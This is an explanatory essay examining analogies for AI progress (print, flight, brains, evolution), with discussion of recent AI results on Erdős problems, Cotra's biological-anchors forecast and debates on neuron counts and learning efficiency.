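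The claims of 2026 were more substantial. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results from Astra that Bloom called "big news". But a list of successes doesn't show how often the models failed.

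Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, therefore had Bloom choose in advance 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026 (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and a limit of 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

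Astra solved three more conjectures when Epoch relaxed the limits. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that all the attempts together cost over $220,000, and that 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures all failed. The scores may understate what the models can do, because putting a proof into Lean can be much harder than finding it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

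One of the extra three was a question that Erdős raised in 1931, when he was 18. Take a set of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that there is a limit to such savings, so that the largest number *N* must always satisfy

*N* ≥ *c* × 2ⁿ

for some fixed *c* greater than zero. The best earlier construction had brought *N* down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the conjecture is false: however small a *c* one picks, some set gets below it. Its proof uses linear algebra to build the sets, and Bloom has since recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

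Two out of 68 is a low rate, although human mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems. More solutions soon followed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 as solved by people or AI as of 29 October, many of them through one OpenAI release.

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts from an unnamed model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42%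 of the main results had a Lean version. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rest could contain problems.

So 722 is not a count of discoveries, and a valid proof can still be unoriginal or unimportant. Astra's five solutions are firmer evidence, because Bloom chose the problems before anyone had solved them and a computer checked the proofs. They show that models can do more than repeat what is in the record. The claim that models discover little is harder to judge, since it depends on what counts as little, but it was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now.

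### Can a new proof still be cultural transmission?

Farrell and colleagues could reply that a model solving an Erdős problem is still searching through human-made material. In Epoch's test, the models had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that experts need time to tell an important new idea from a repackaging of old ones. People also chose the questions, and in much of mathematics choosing a question is harder than answering it.

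But human mathematicians also combine known techniques. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution from before August that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. If that solution counts as transmission, so does much of the work in mathematics journals. Describing what models do as transmission is then no reason to predict that they will discover little.

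A better defence is that mathematics is a special case. A proof shows what the axioms already imply, so a model can find one without learning any new fact about the physical world. A chemist, by contrast, usually has to make a compound to find out whether it is stable. Yiu and colleagues tied innovation to contact with a changing world, and proofs don't test that part of their claim.

Farrell and colleagues say that language models make things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity. A model connected to the proof checker Lean may have none either, but Lean rejects its mistakes and the model can try again. Yiu and colleagues acknowledged that systems trained by reinforcement learning come closer to seeking the truth, and developers now use that method on general-purpose models. Their account therefore fits a model that only continues text better than one working with tools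 that test its answers.

### What the printing press did

Comparisons of AI to print often begin with the claim that the press democratised knowledge. Fang and colleagues, for example, write that the press "democratized information" and vastly expanded literacy.

In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, Drimmer (2025), a historian of art and books, thinks the claim in the title makes little sense. She starts with the term "printing press". People in ancient Mesopotamia pressed images into clay with cylinder seals, and people in Asia printed from woodblocks in the 8th century, so mechanical copying alone can't explain what happened in Europe. If the cause was Gutenberg's machine, it still needed paper, roads and waterways, and customers who could already read. His backers would hardly have invested so much in a product with no market.

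She also objects to the word "democratised". Democratisation means giving more people political representation, whereas the press made a commodity cheaper, and cheap goods can harm a democracy. She questions "knowledge" too, because much of what was printed was rubbish and people have always learned many things without books.

The best-known scholarly case for the importance of print, the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), does not depend on the slogan. Eisenstein argued that print changed what scholars could do with texts. Scribes added errors each time they copied a book, so texts tended to get worse. Printing put nearly identical copies in many cities at once. Readers far apart could compare the same table or map and report its mistakes, and the printer could correct them in the next edition. The young astronomer Tycho Brahe could compare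 tables based on Ptolemy with tables based on Copernicus and find that neither matched his observations. Eisenstein called the press *an* agent of change, which allows for other causes, including the paper, roads and readers on Drimmer's list.

Other historians think even this credits the machine with too much. Adrian Johns, in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), pointed to errors and piracy in early printing and argued that people had to make print trustworthy. If he is right, print supports the view that institutions matter most. People have begun similar work to make AI-generated mathematics trustworthy. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians urged AI companies to publish results promptly and disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. OpenAI's collection has rules for revisions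 and citations, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

The scholars in Eisenstein's account could correct one another because they were reading the same page. A chatbot, by contrast, usually gives each user a separate answer in private, so a user who spots a mistake has no shared edition to correct and no other readers to warn.

The economist Daron Acemoglu and two co-authors have modelled how private answers could wear down shared knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the mechanism to one line:

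next stock of knowledge = (1 − *δ*) × present stock + *λ* × average human effort

Here *δ* is the share of knowledge lost in each period, and *λ* is how much a unit of effort adds for everyone. When AI gives good answers, people make less effort, so the stock of knowledge shrinks. The AI draws on the same stock, so its answers eventually get worse. The stock collapses only if people cut their effort sharply, and nobody has measured whether they do.

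Some evidence supports the first step. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Kallel and El Louadi point out that some of that reasoning may have moved to private chats and internal company sites. They also criticise the assumption that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge, and the published Lean proofs are a clear counterexample.

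### As wide as the record, but without goals

The comparison with print is more definite about generality than the comparison with engines. It implies that a model's abilities should be about as broad as recorded culture, strong where people have written a lot and weak where they have written little. Drimmer remarks that she didn't learn to rollerblade from words on paper, and much of what a good manager knows about a particular firm isn't on paper either. The comparison explains how one model can handle both contract law and cookery without being fitted to each separately, but not how Astra learned the rules of private games it had no written account of.

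The comparison is least useful for systems that pursue goals, because a book does nothing between readings. Astra's successful attempts at the Erdős problems took 5 to 84 hours of working time. In Epoch's standard set-up, the model could run code, keep a to-do list, delegate parts of the work to other agents and revise proofs that the checker rejected. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all of the October results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

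Bureaucracies are a closer match than books, since a tax office pursues an aim for decades while its staff come and go. Farrell and colleagues warn against treating states and markets as agents, and would presumably say the same of Astra. But a tax office depends on officials who can question or refuse an order, while an AI agent can take hundreds of steps after its instruction without a person considering any of them.

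Farrell and colleagues accepted that more agent-like AI might arrive one day but treated it as a separate subject from large models. Developers have since built such agents out of large models, so the two subjects are now harder to separate.

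## What does the invention of the aeroplane suggest about copying the brain?

An AI agent that works towards a goal for hours is more like an animal than a book, so the brain is the obvious comparison. Artificial neural networks take their name and basic idea from brain cells, which pass signals to one another through connections of varying strength, but they leave out most other features of the brain. Brains probably learn by a different procedure from the one developers use, rely on many chemical messengers, and can sometimes shift a function to a new area after an injury. Sceptics have often cited such differences as reasons to expect that AI as capable as people is a long way off.

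Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, replied that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build, because evolution would have produced them even if engineers could match the brain with something simple and wasteful. He cited the aeroplane as a precedent. It has no feathers and doesn't flap, and people built it while much about bird flight still puzzled them.

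### Why the brain would look complicated anyway

Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have produced the human brain even if a simple network, ten times its size and with ten times as much training, could do whatever a person can. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even harder. A childhood ten times longer would give predators many more chances, so inborn instincts are safer than learning everything from scratch. Evolving clever special-purpose parts adds little difficulty, since natural selection works on millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway. Some of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with ability, because an intelligent animal with no instincts might not be interested in having young.

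Engineers can accept size and waste, because a data centre doesn't have to fit through a birth canal.

The reasoning has a simple form in probability. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. Here the comparison is

P(complicated brain, if powerful AI is hard to build) ÷ P(complicated brain, if it is easy)

and if Kokotajlo is right, the ratio is close to 1. The brain's complexity should then hardly change anyone's estimate. It doesn't follow that AI is easy, since there may be other reasons to expect difficulty.

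### Shorty and Longs

Kokotajlo presents the dispute as a conversation between Shorty, who expects powerful AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't. He pairs it with the same conversation about flying machines in the late 1800s.

| | Flying machines | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What Shorty thinks matters most | Engine power and engine weight | Network size and training time |
| Shorty's milestone | An engine as powerful for its weight as bird muscle | A network as big as a human brain, with a human lifetime of training |
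| What Longs says nobody understands | How birds soar without flapping, and how they steer | How brains learn from so little data |
| What Longs fears it will take | Generations of crashed machines, with small changes each time | Generations of brain-sized networks, evolved as brains were |

Shorty expects the remaining details to take a few years once engineers reach the milestone. Longs thinks "details" is a poor word for something evolution needed billions of generations to find.

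Shorty is confident because extra power increases the number of designs that would fly, so inventors need less insight to find one. Kokotajlo expects bigger networks and longer training to do the same for AI. He accepts that extra power doesn't make a bad design work, and that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times stronger. He illustrated the benefit of extra power with an imagined craft whose engines were so strong that a few rotors and a low centre of gravity would be enough. He has since conceded that a low centre of gravity wouldn't keep it steady, so the craft would also need a means of control, which extra power doesn't provide.

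### Engines and bird muscle

Before looking up any figures, Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the deciding factor. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the power and weight of historical engines and plot them by date. The ratio rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. Human muscle at its best produces roughly a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, which helps explain why people who strapped on wings and flapped failed to fly.

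Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines. Most of the steam entries give the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up about half of that, so those points should be somewhat higher, though the two highest steam points need no such correction. The line for bird muscle comes from a single species. Kokotajlo calls the case weak evidence and says he would like to see whether flight was typical of attempts to build something that already exists in nature.

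His guess was also less of a forecast than it sounds. He made it before seeing the engine data, but he already knew when aeroplanes had appeared and that engines had been improving for a long time.

There is a physical reason for power-to-weight to matter, however. For level flight, in consistent units,

power needed ÷ weight = speed ÷ (lift ÷ drag)

where lift is the upward force on the wings and drag is the resistance of the air. A craft with twice as much lift for the same drag needs half the power. So a better wing can stand in for a better engine, and the history of engines is only half of the story.

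### What the Wright brothers added

The usual account of the Wright brothers focuses on wing design and control. When their early gliders produced less lift than they expected from published tables, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and tested some 200 small wing shapes. They also worked out how to steer. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards recover their balance by twisting their wingtips, so the brothers added wires that let the pilot twist the glider's wings. By the end of 1902, before they had an engine, they had a glider they could control in every direction.

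The Wright brothers succeeded in flying where Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, failed, even though his engine had a much higher power-to-weight ratio. Langley's 1903 petrol engine produced about 52 horsepower, against about 12 for the Wrights', and weighed roughly the same. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River straight after launching in October, and again on 8 December. The Wrights flew nine days later.

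Kokotajlo says that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who invented it. The dates partly support him. Two rival teams tried within days of each other, and in 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew near Paris in a very different machine. But French pilots still turned clumsily until Wilbur Wright showed them his controls in 1908. Good engines seem to have made the problem worth attacking and within reach, and people then solved it by experiment in a few years. For AI, this would mean that forecasters can use computing power to judge roughly when to start watching, but not whether the missing ideas will take three years or thirty.

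### Langley's steam plane

In 1896, seven years before the Wrights flew, Langley's unmanned steam-powered craft made several flights of more than half a mile, several times as far as the Wrights managed on their first day. *Are LLMs a Langley steam plane?* (2025) suggests that language models may likewise be fine engineering that something better will replace before they have much effect. The Wrights' machine, by contrast, led fairly directly to the airliners of later decades.

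The post's second possibility is "Newhart's airline". The comedian Bob Newhart imagined a businessman trying to sell tickets on the Wrights' first aeroplane, with passengers on the wings and a landing every 105 feet. By this analogy, language models might be a sound technology that companies are pushing into service too early. The writer leaned towards the comparison with Langley instead.

The Langley comparison works as a forecast only if some part of a language model corresponds to the steam engine, and the post doesn't name one. If that part is the transformer, replacing it could leave the training data, the computing centres and the general method in place, which would be more like a change of engine than a dead end. Langley also changed engines and still failed, so steam was not his only problem.

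The claim that something else will arrive before language models have a major effect also looks wrong now. People and companies use language models on a huge scale, whereas nobody put Langley's steam craft to use. Since the post appeared, the models have also learned private games and settled open conjectures. They may still have a successor, but that would not make them a failure. Propeller aircraft carried passengers for decades before jets took over the long routes.

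### Learning from little data

Kokotajlo doesn't reject every argument that starts from the brain. Someone who points to a property that brains have and AI lacks must show two things:

- Powerful AI needs the property. Aeroplanes turned out not to need flapping, or a bird's economy with energy.
- Engineers won't find it soon after they have networks of sufficient size and enough training time. Steering an aircraft was necessary, but it didn't take long to solve.

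Kokotajlo's worked example is data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. The weak form of the objection is that powerful AI must be far off because AI needs far more data than people do, and a person who learned that slowly would be severely disabled. He replies that aeroplanes work even though a bird that wasted as much energy would soon die.

He then gives a stronger version of the argument. AI could learn call-centre work or truck driving from plentiful data, but the jobs that would transform the world include running companies, leading armies and designing chips. By the time a slow learner had enough experience of such a job, the job would have changed or the learner would have made a series of ruinous mistakes. He concludes that efficient learning is necessary. On the second requirement, he argues that researchers had tried for decades to make AI learn from less data. Larger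 networks do learn more efficiently, but on this argument, if the trend continued, they would still learn less efficiently than people even after growing several hundredfold or more.

Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it. He had made up its factual claims for the sake of the example and suspected some were false. He also thought someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that energy efficiency or steering would delay flight for a long time.

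The claim about decades of failure soon looked weaker. Later in 2021, researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley described EfficientZero, a system that beat the typical human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, roughly as much practice as the human testers had. But it was specialised for those games. General-purpose models are harder to compare with people, because their pretraining still takes vastly more text than a child hears, but they can learn quickly in use, as GPT-6 Astra did with the rules of unfamiliar games.

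So slow learning in training has not stopped developers from building useful general models, much as heavy fuel consumption didn't stop aeroplanes. The stronger objection still applies in one respect, because a model's internal numbers stay fixed in ordinary use. Whatever it learns about a company has to be stored as notes or other text, whereas a manager's judgment changes over years in the job. It is unclear whether a manager's work needs lasting changes of that kind, or how long developers would take to provide them.

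### The brain as a number

Shorty's milestone is based on comparing a network with a brain, and several people had already used such comparisons to predict when human-level AI would arrive. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's operations per second to predict 2010 in a 1988 forecast, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

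Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most elaborate attempt to forecast AI by comparison with the brain in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which became known as "biological anchors". Earlier forecasters had asked how much computation it takes to run a brain. Cotra asked how much it would take to train a model to a similar level, and when somebody could afford it. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that the brain gives some idea of how much computation is needed, but not that engineers would copy its design.

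The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain. A person of 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime. Cotra raised this a great deal, partly because machines are often less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and partly because developers had already trained AI on comparable amounts without transforming anything. She also considered other ways to count the brain's "training". Epoch AI lists the results:

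| Anchor | What it takes as a guide | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | A brain-scale network that gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
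| Network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these were much too low. For comparison, training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP.

The three network anchors follow from a multiplication:

training computation = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per try × number of tries

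The number of tries grows with the size of the network. The length of each try depends on how long it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse, which is quick for naming the animal in a photo and slow for planning a career. Cotra was most uncertain about this length. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains why long tasks may not need long tries. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence might produce a whole essay one sentence at a time, without practising on whole essays. He estimated that the full training would cost about a million trillion dollars at the prices of the time, far more than the world's wealth.

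Cotra expected that cost to become affordable. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She chose 2050 as her median date, and her model gave about an 8% chance before 2030. Shorty's milestone, a brain-sized network with a lifetime of training, is closest to Cotra's lifetime anchor, which she weighted least.

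### Six years later

By 2026, Cotra's median estimate of 2050 looked late to many forecasters. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks for the mistake. Alexander credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and with coming close on how fast spending on computation would grow and how fast its price would fall.

Cotra greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. In 2025, John Crox checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 200%. Combined with growth in the computation itself, this made "effective computation" rise 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that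 compounds to a factor of about 140,000 instead of about 600. The algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap, measured in powers of ten.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of close to 70% a year, but she assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet aim at it directly, as they could at matching AlexNet. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Alexander explains that the measured rate depends heavily on the task, and that methods improve much faster at the frontier than on a task as easy as AlexNet's.

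The corrected figure is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates that the computation needed halves every six to eight months, about a three- to fourfold reduction a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least computation, and estimates a 16- to 60-fold reduction a year.

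With the newer data, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound apart from its inputs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 2030 is still a forecast. People have been able to check how fast computation grew, but not how much of it transformative AI requires, which is the only part of the model that came from biology.

Alexander reports that the biological part hardly affected the answer, because the extreme anchors cancelled out and the middle one alone gives almost the same date. Growth rates explain why. At 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by about three years, and at 3.6-fold a year by more than five. But the anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, which is about thirteen years even at the faster rate, and the middle one isn't right just because the extremes balance. Ahuja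 and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* starts from the sunlight reaching the Earth and gets an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for evolution, fairly close to Cotra's 10⁴¹. A more accurate estimate of evolution's computation still wouldn't show that engineers must repeat evolution's work.

*Open Thread 422* on Alexander's blog passes on a reader's criticism that bears more directly on the aeroplane comparison. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, questioned how Cotra judged AI to be roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain. She drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He pointed out that most of these had little to do with the AI of 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Kokotajlo's graph used data on engines, which are directly relevant to powered flight.

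### From wings to minds

The argument that the brain's complexity doesn't show how hard AI is to build holds up well. The models of 2026 write software and prove theorems, even though they still lack most of the features on the sceptics' list.

Flight is less useful for predicting what AI will need. Anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground, and physicists can calculate the power it takes, but no single test measures mental ability as clearly. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, but nobody has one for how well it would run a company. Knowing the physical requirements doesn't guarantee quick success either. Physicists have known for decades how hot and dense a fusion reactor's fuel must be and how long they must confine it, but there is still no fusion power station. Flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence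 evolved only once as far as anyone knows, so flight may be easier to invent.

An aeroplane carries far more than a bird and flies much faster, but it can't perch on a branch, find its own food or heal a damaged wing. Airlines don't need those abilities. Similarly, if a model keeps what it learns about a firm only as written notes, that limitation may matter little when it drafts a contract, but a good deal if someone puts it in charge of the firm.

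## Does human intelligence show how general ability arises?

Richard Ngo's main argument for the generalisation-based approach, in which AI reuses on new tasks what it learned on others, starts from the fact that people can do work their ancestors never did. Natural selection shaped the human brain in small groups that found food, raised children and competed for status. Childhood then added years of play, talk and schooling. Neither included quarterly accounts or negotiations with a regulator, yet some adults become executives who handle both. Ngo concluded that skills built on one set of tasks can carry over to very different ones, and that developers might get an AI executive in the same way.

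A single case is enough to show that abilities evolved for one way of life can transfer to another. It is harder to say how far they transfer, because people designed modern jobs to suit human abilities. No profession was built on multiplying ten-digit numbers in the head, for example, because hardly anyone could do it. Companies depend on meetings, alliances and reputations, which a hunter-gatherer would partly recognise. Modern work may therefore be closer to the life humans evolved for than it looks.

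People also practise their jobs for years, and the skills they gain can stay very narrow. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Faloon trained a student to repeat strings of random digits. After more than 230 hours, he had gone from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered the digits as race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. When the researchers switched to letters, he could recall only about six. The skill hardly transferred, but he had used his knowledge of running to invent the method, which is the sort of transfer Ngo had in mind.

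Ngo also considered that general ability might have depended on something peculiar to human history, such as a long contest among our ancestors to outwit one another. If so, developers might have to recreate that contest in training. But this might be unnecessary for language models, because they learn from text written by people whose ancestors went through it.

### Training as evolution, training as childhood

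The claim that AI is like evolution is ambiguous. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separates its possible meanings in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). When developers train a system to play Pac-Man, an inner algorithm plays the game by turning pixels into moves. The training procedure is an outer algorithm, or outer search, that repeatedly edits the inner one to improve it. Evolution has the same two-layer structure, with natural selection as the outer search and the brain as the inner algorithm it found.

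But a person's life contains another search, because people also learn. Training could therefore correspond to either process:

| In AI | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' code | No close counterpart | The genome |
| Training | Natural selection over many generations | Learning from birth to adulthood |
| The trained model | A newborn's brain, ready to learn | An adult's knowledge and habits |
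| Work on one request | Learning and acting during life | An adult thinking |

Models seem to learn slowly or quickly depending on whether we compare their training to a lifetime or to evolution. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on some 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so they had over 100,000 times as much language. If training is like a lifetime, the models learn extremely slowly, and researchers have yet to find what lets a child learn from so little. If training is like evolution, the text corresponds to hundreds of millions of years of selection, and a child's learning should be compared with what a finished model picks up while someone is using it. A model can learn quickly in this way, for example by picking up the meaning of an invented word from one definition.

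Byrnes prefers the comparison with a lifetime. Engineers designed flying machines rather than breeding them over many generations, and researchers, not automated searches, invented all the well-known learning algorithms. He thinks this makes sense because automated search suits programs that are too complicated for people to design but quick to run, such as one that labels photographs. Learning algorithms have fairly simple principles, but a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and a search would need a great many runs. He expected people to keep designing the learning algorithm and let it acquire knowledge on its own.

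Byrnes also expected AGI to keep learning while it worked, as people do when they revise what they know in the middle of a conversation. A person who couldn't do this would be like an amnesiac. GPT-3 did not learn this way. Byrnes granted that its early layers "learn" things that later layers use, but he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI.

The models of 2026 make that doubt harder to maintain, though they don't settle it. When GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of an unfamiliar game, its weights stay fixed, and it uses a method that came from training rather than from an engineer. People designed the transformer and the training procedure, as Byrnes expected, but training then produced a system that learns in its own way, which is more like evolution. Karpathy has also described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, because it saves a model from starting with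 nothing.

Biology doesn't fit either column of the table very well. The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to the idea that evolution programmed the brain. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, he points out that evolution does not set the strengths of the connections between neurons, because the genome doesn't contain them. The genome is also too small to store them. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 150 trillion connections, which would need about 25,000 times that space even at one bit each. Training an AI model, by contrast, sets every connection strength directly.

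The genome still passes on a great deal. A newborn zebra can run within about an hour, too soon to have learned by trial and error. It seems to inherit a way of growing a brain that is nearly ready to control running at birth, and pretraining has no obvious counterpart to this.

Brette also objects that the brain has no equivalent of a neural network's division between numbers that stay fixed during use and numbers that change. Engineers choose that division in a network, whereas the brain's connections keep changing as it works. This matters for the comparison with a lifetime, because a person has no point at which training ends and use begins, so an argument that depends on where training stops has no biological basis.

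### A ladder of brains

Other comparisons skip the search and go straight to the brains. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has suggested looking at what evolution could do with different amounts of computation. Each tenfold increase, roughly, leads from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and people. If developers know how large a network is, they might then guess which animal it should match. Estimates of the number of neurons give the ladder some figures:

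| Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | about 1 million |
| Pigeon | 310 million |
| Raven | 2.17 billion |
| Dog | 2.25 billion |
| Brown bear | 9.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion |
| Human | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion |

The ranking looks sensible until the last row, the elephant. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) estimated the elephant's neuron count by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, then staining and counting the nuclei in small samples. Their elephant, a single adult male, had three times as many neurons as a person. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, among other things. They suggested that the trunk might be one reason. The elephant's cerebral cortex, a region heavily involved in perceiving and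 planning, weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in the human cortex.

So people rank above elephants if only the cortex counts. That may well be the right measure, but the group had earlier proposed that ability goes with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, and by that measure elephants rank far above people. Older measures had similar problems. Elephants and whales have heavier brains than people. People rank first, at 7 or 8, on the ratio of actual brain size to the size expected for an animal's body, but on that measure capuchin monkeys rank above the great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible. When researchers keep the measures that put humans on top and drop those that don't, the fact that humans rank first can't count as evidence for the measures they keep.

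Humans may not rank first even when only cortical neurons are counted. A separate group estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up most of a mammal's cortex. That is more than twice the human figure, but the group used a different counting method, so the numbers may not be strictly comparable.

The lower part of the ranking is also doubtful. The brown bear has four times as many neurons as the dog, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017) found that dogs have more of them in the cortex. Ravens and dogs have about the same number of neurons in the table, and a chimpanzee has about thirteen times as many as a raven. Yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that young ravens did about as well as chimpanzees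 and orangutans on a standard set of tests, except in areas such as spatial memory. The study tested only eight ravens, all raised by hand. According to *Bird brains*, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and more of them are in the forebrain. This explains how a small head can hold so many neurons, but not how ravens could do about as well as chimpanzees with a thirteenth of the number.

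### The human brain as a large primate brain

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who led the elephant study, argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". Neuroscientists had long treated it as a special case, with 100 billion neurons and an oversized cortex. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so brain weight rises much faster than the number of neurons. Larger primate brains have more neurons of about the same average size. She estimated that a rodent would need a brain of more than 30 kilograms to have as many neurons as a human brain, which weighs about 1.5 kilograms.

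Later measurements fit this pattern. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human cortex has the share of neurons expected for a primate, and that some other primates have a higher share. Humans stand out for their total number of neurons. Such a large brain needs a lot of energy, and MIRI's *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014) introduces Herculano-Houzel's view that our ancestors could not have met this need without a major change in diet, which she attributes to cooking.

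This finding appeals to people who expect larger neural networks to become more general without any new idea. If evolution got from ape to human by adding more of the same, perhaps engineers can too. The finding gives them some support, because it removes one reason to think the human brain needed a special new design.

But neuron counts don't measure how the neurons connect. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, a 2024 review, also finds few qualitative differences between human brains and those of other primates, and notes that other primates have counterparts of the areas people use for language. It does list many differences in single cells and genes, but nobody knows which of them matter. People also have more culture than chimpanzees. A chief executive relies on writing, arithmetic, law and thousands of years of other people's discoveries. Someone with the same 86 billion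 neurons, raised without language or teaching, could not run a company. The ladder attributes abilities to the brain alone that come from the brain and its culture together. A language model of any size, by contrast, gets much of that culture in pretraining.

### Ghosts, not animals

Karpathy thinks animals are the wrong starting point for understanding current AI models. He wrote a short essay in October 2025, *Animals vs Ghosts*, partly in response to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wants machines to learn from experience as animals do. Karpathy likes that aim but doesn't think it describes current work. He calls today's models ghosts and describes them, in a line quoted by the blogger lnebres in *speaking with ghosts*, as "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents with some sprinkle on top".

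He explained his reasoning in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel later that month. As Willison (2025) quotes him, developers are "not doing training by evolution" but by imitating people and what they have put on the internet. He is wary of taking hints from the brain because it came from a different process. Unlike an animal, a model has no body to feed and protect and no line of ancestors that survived long enough to breed. It begins with what people chose to write down.

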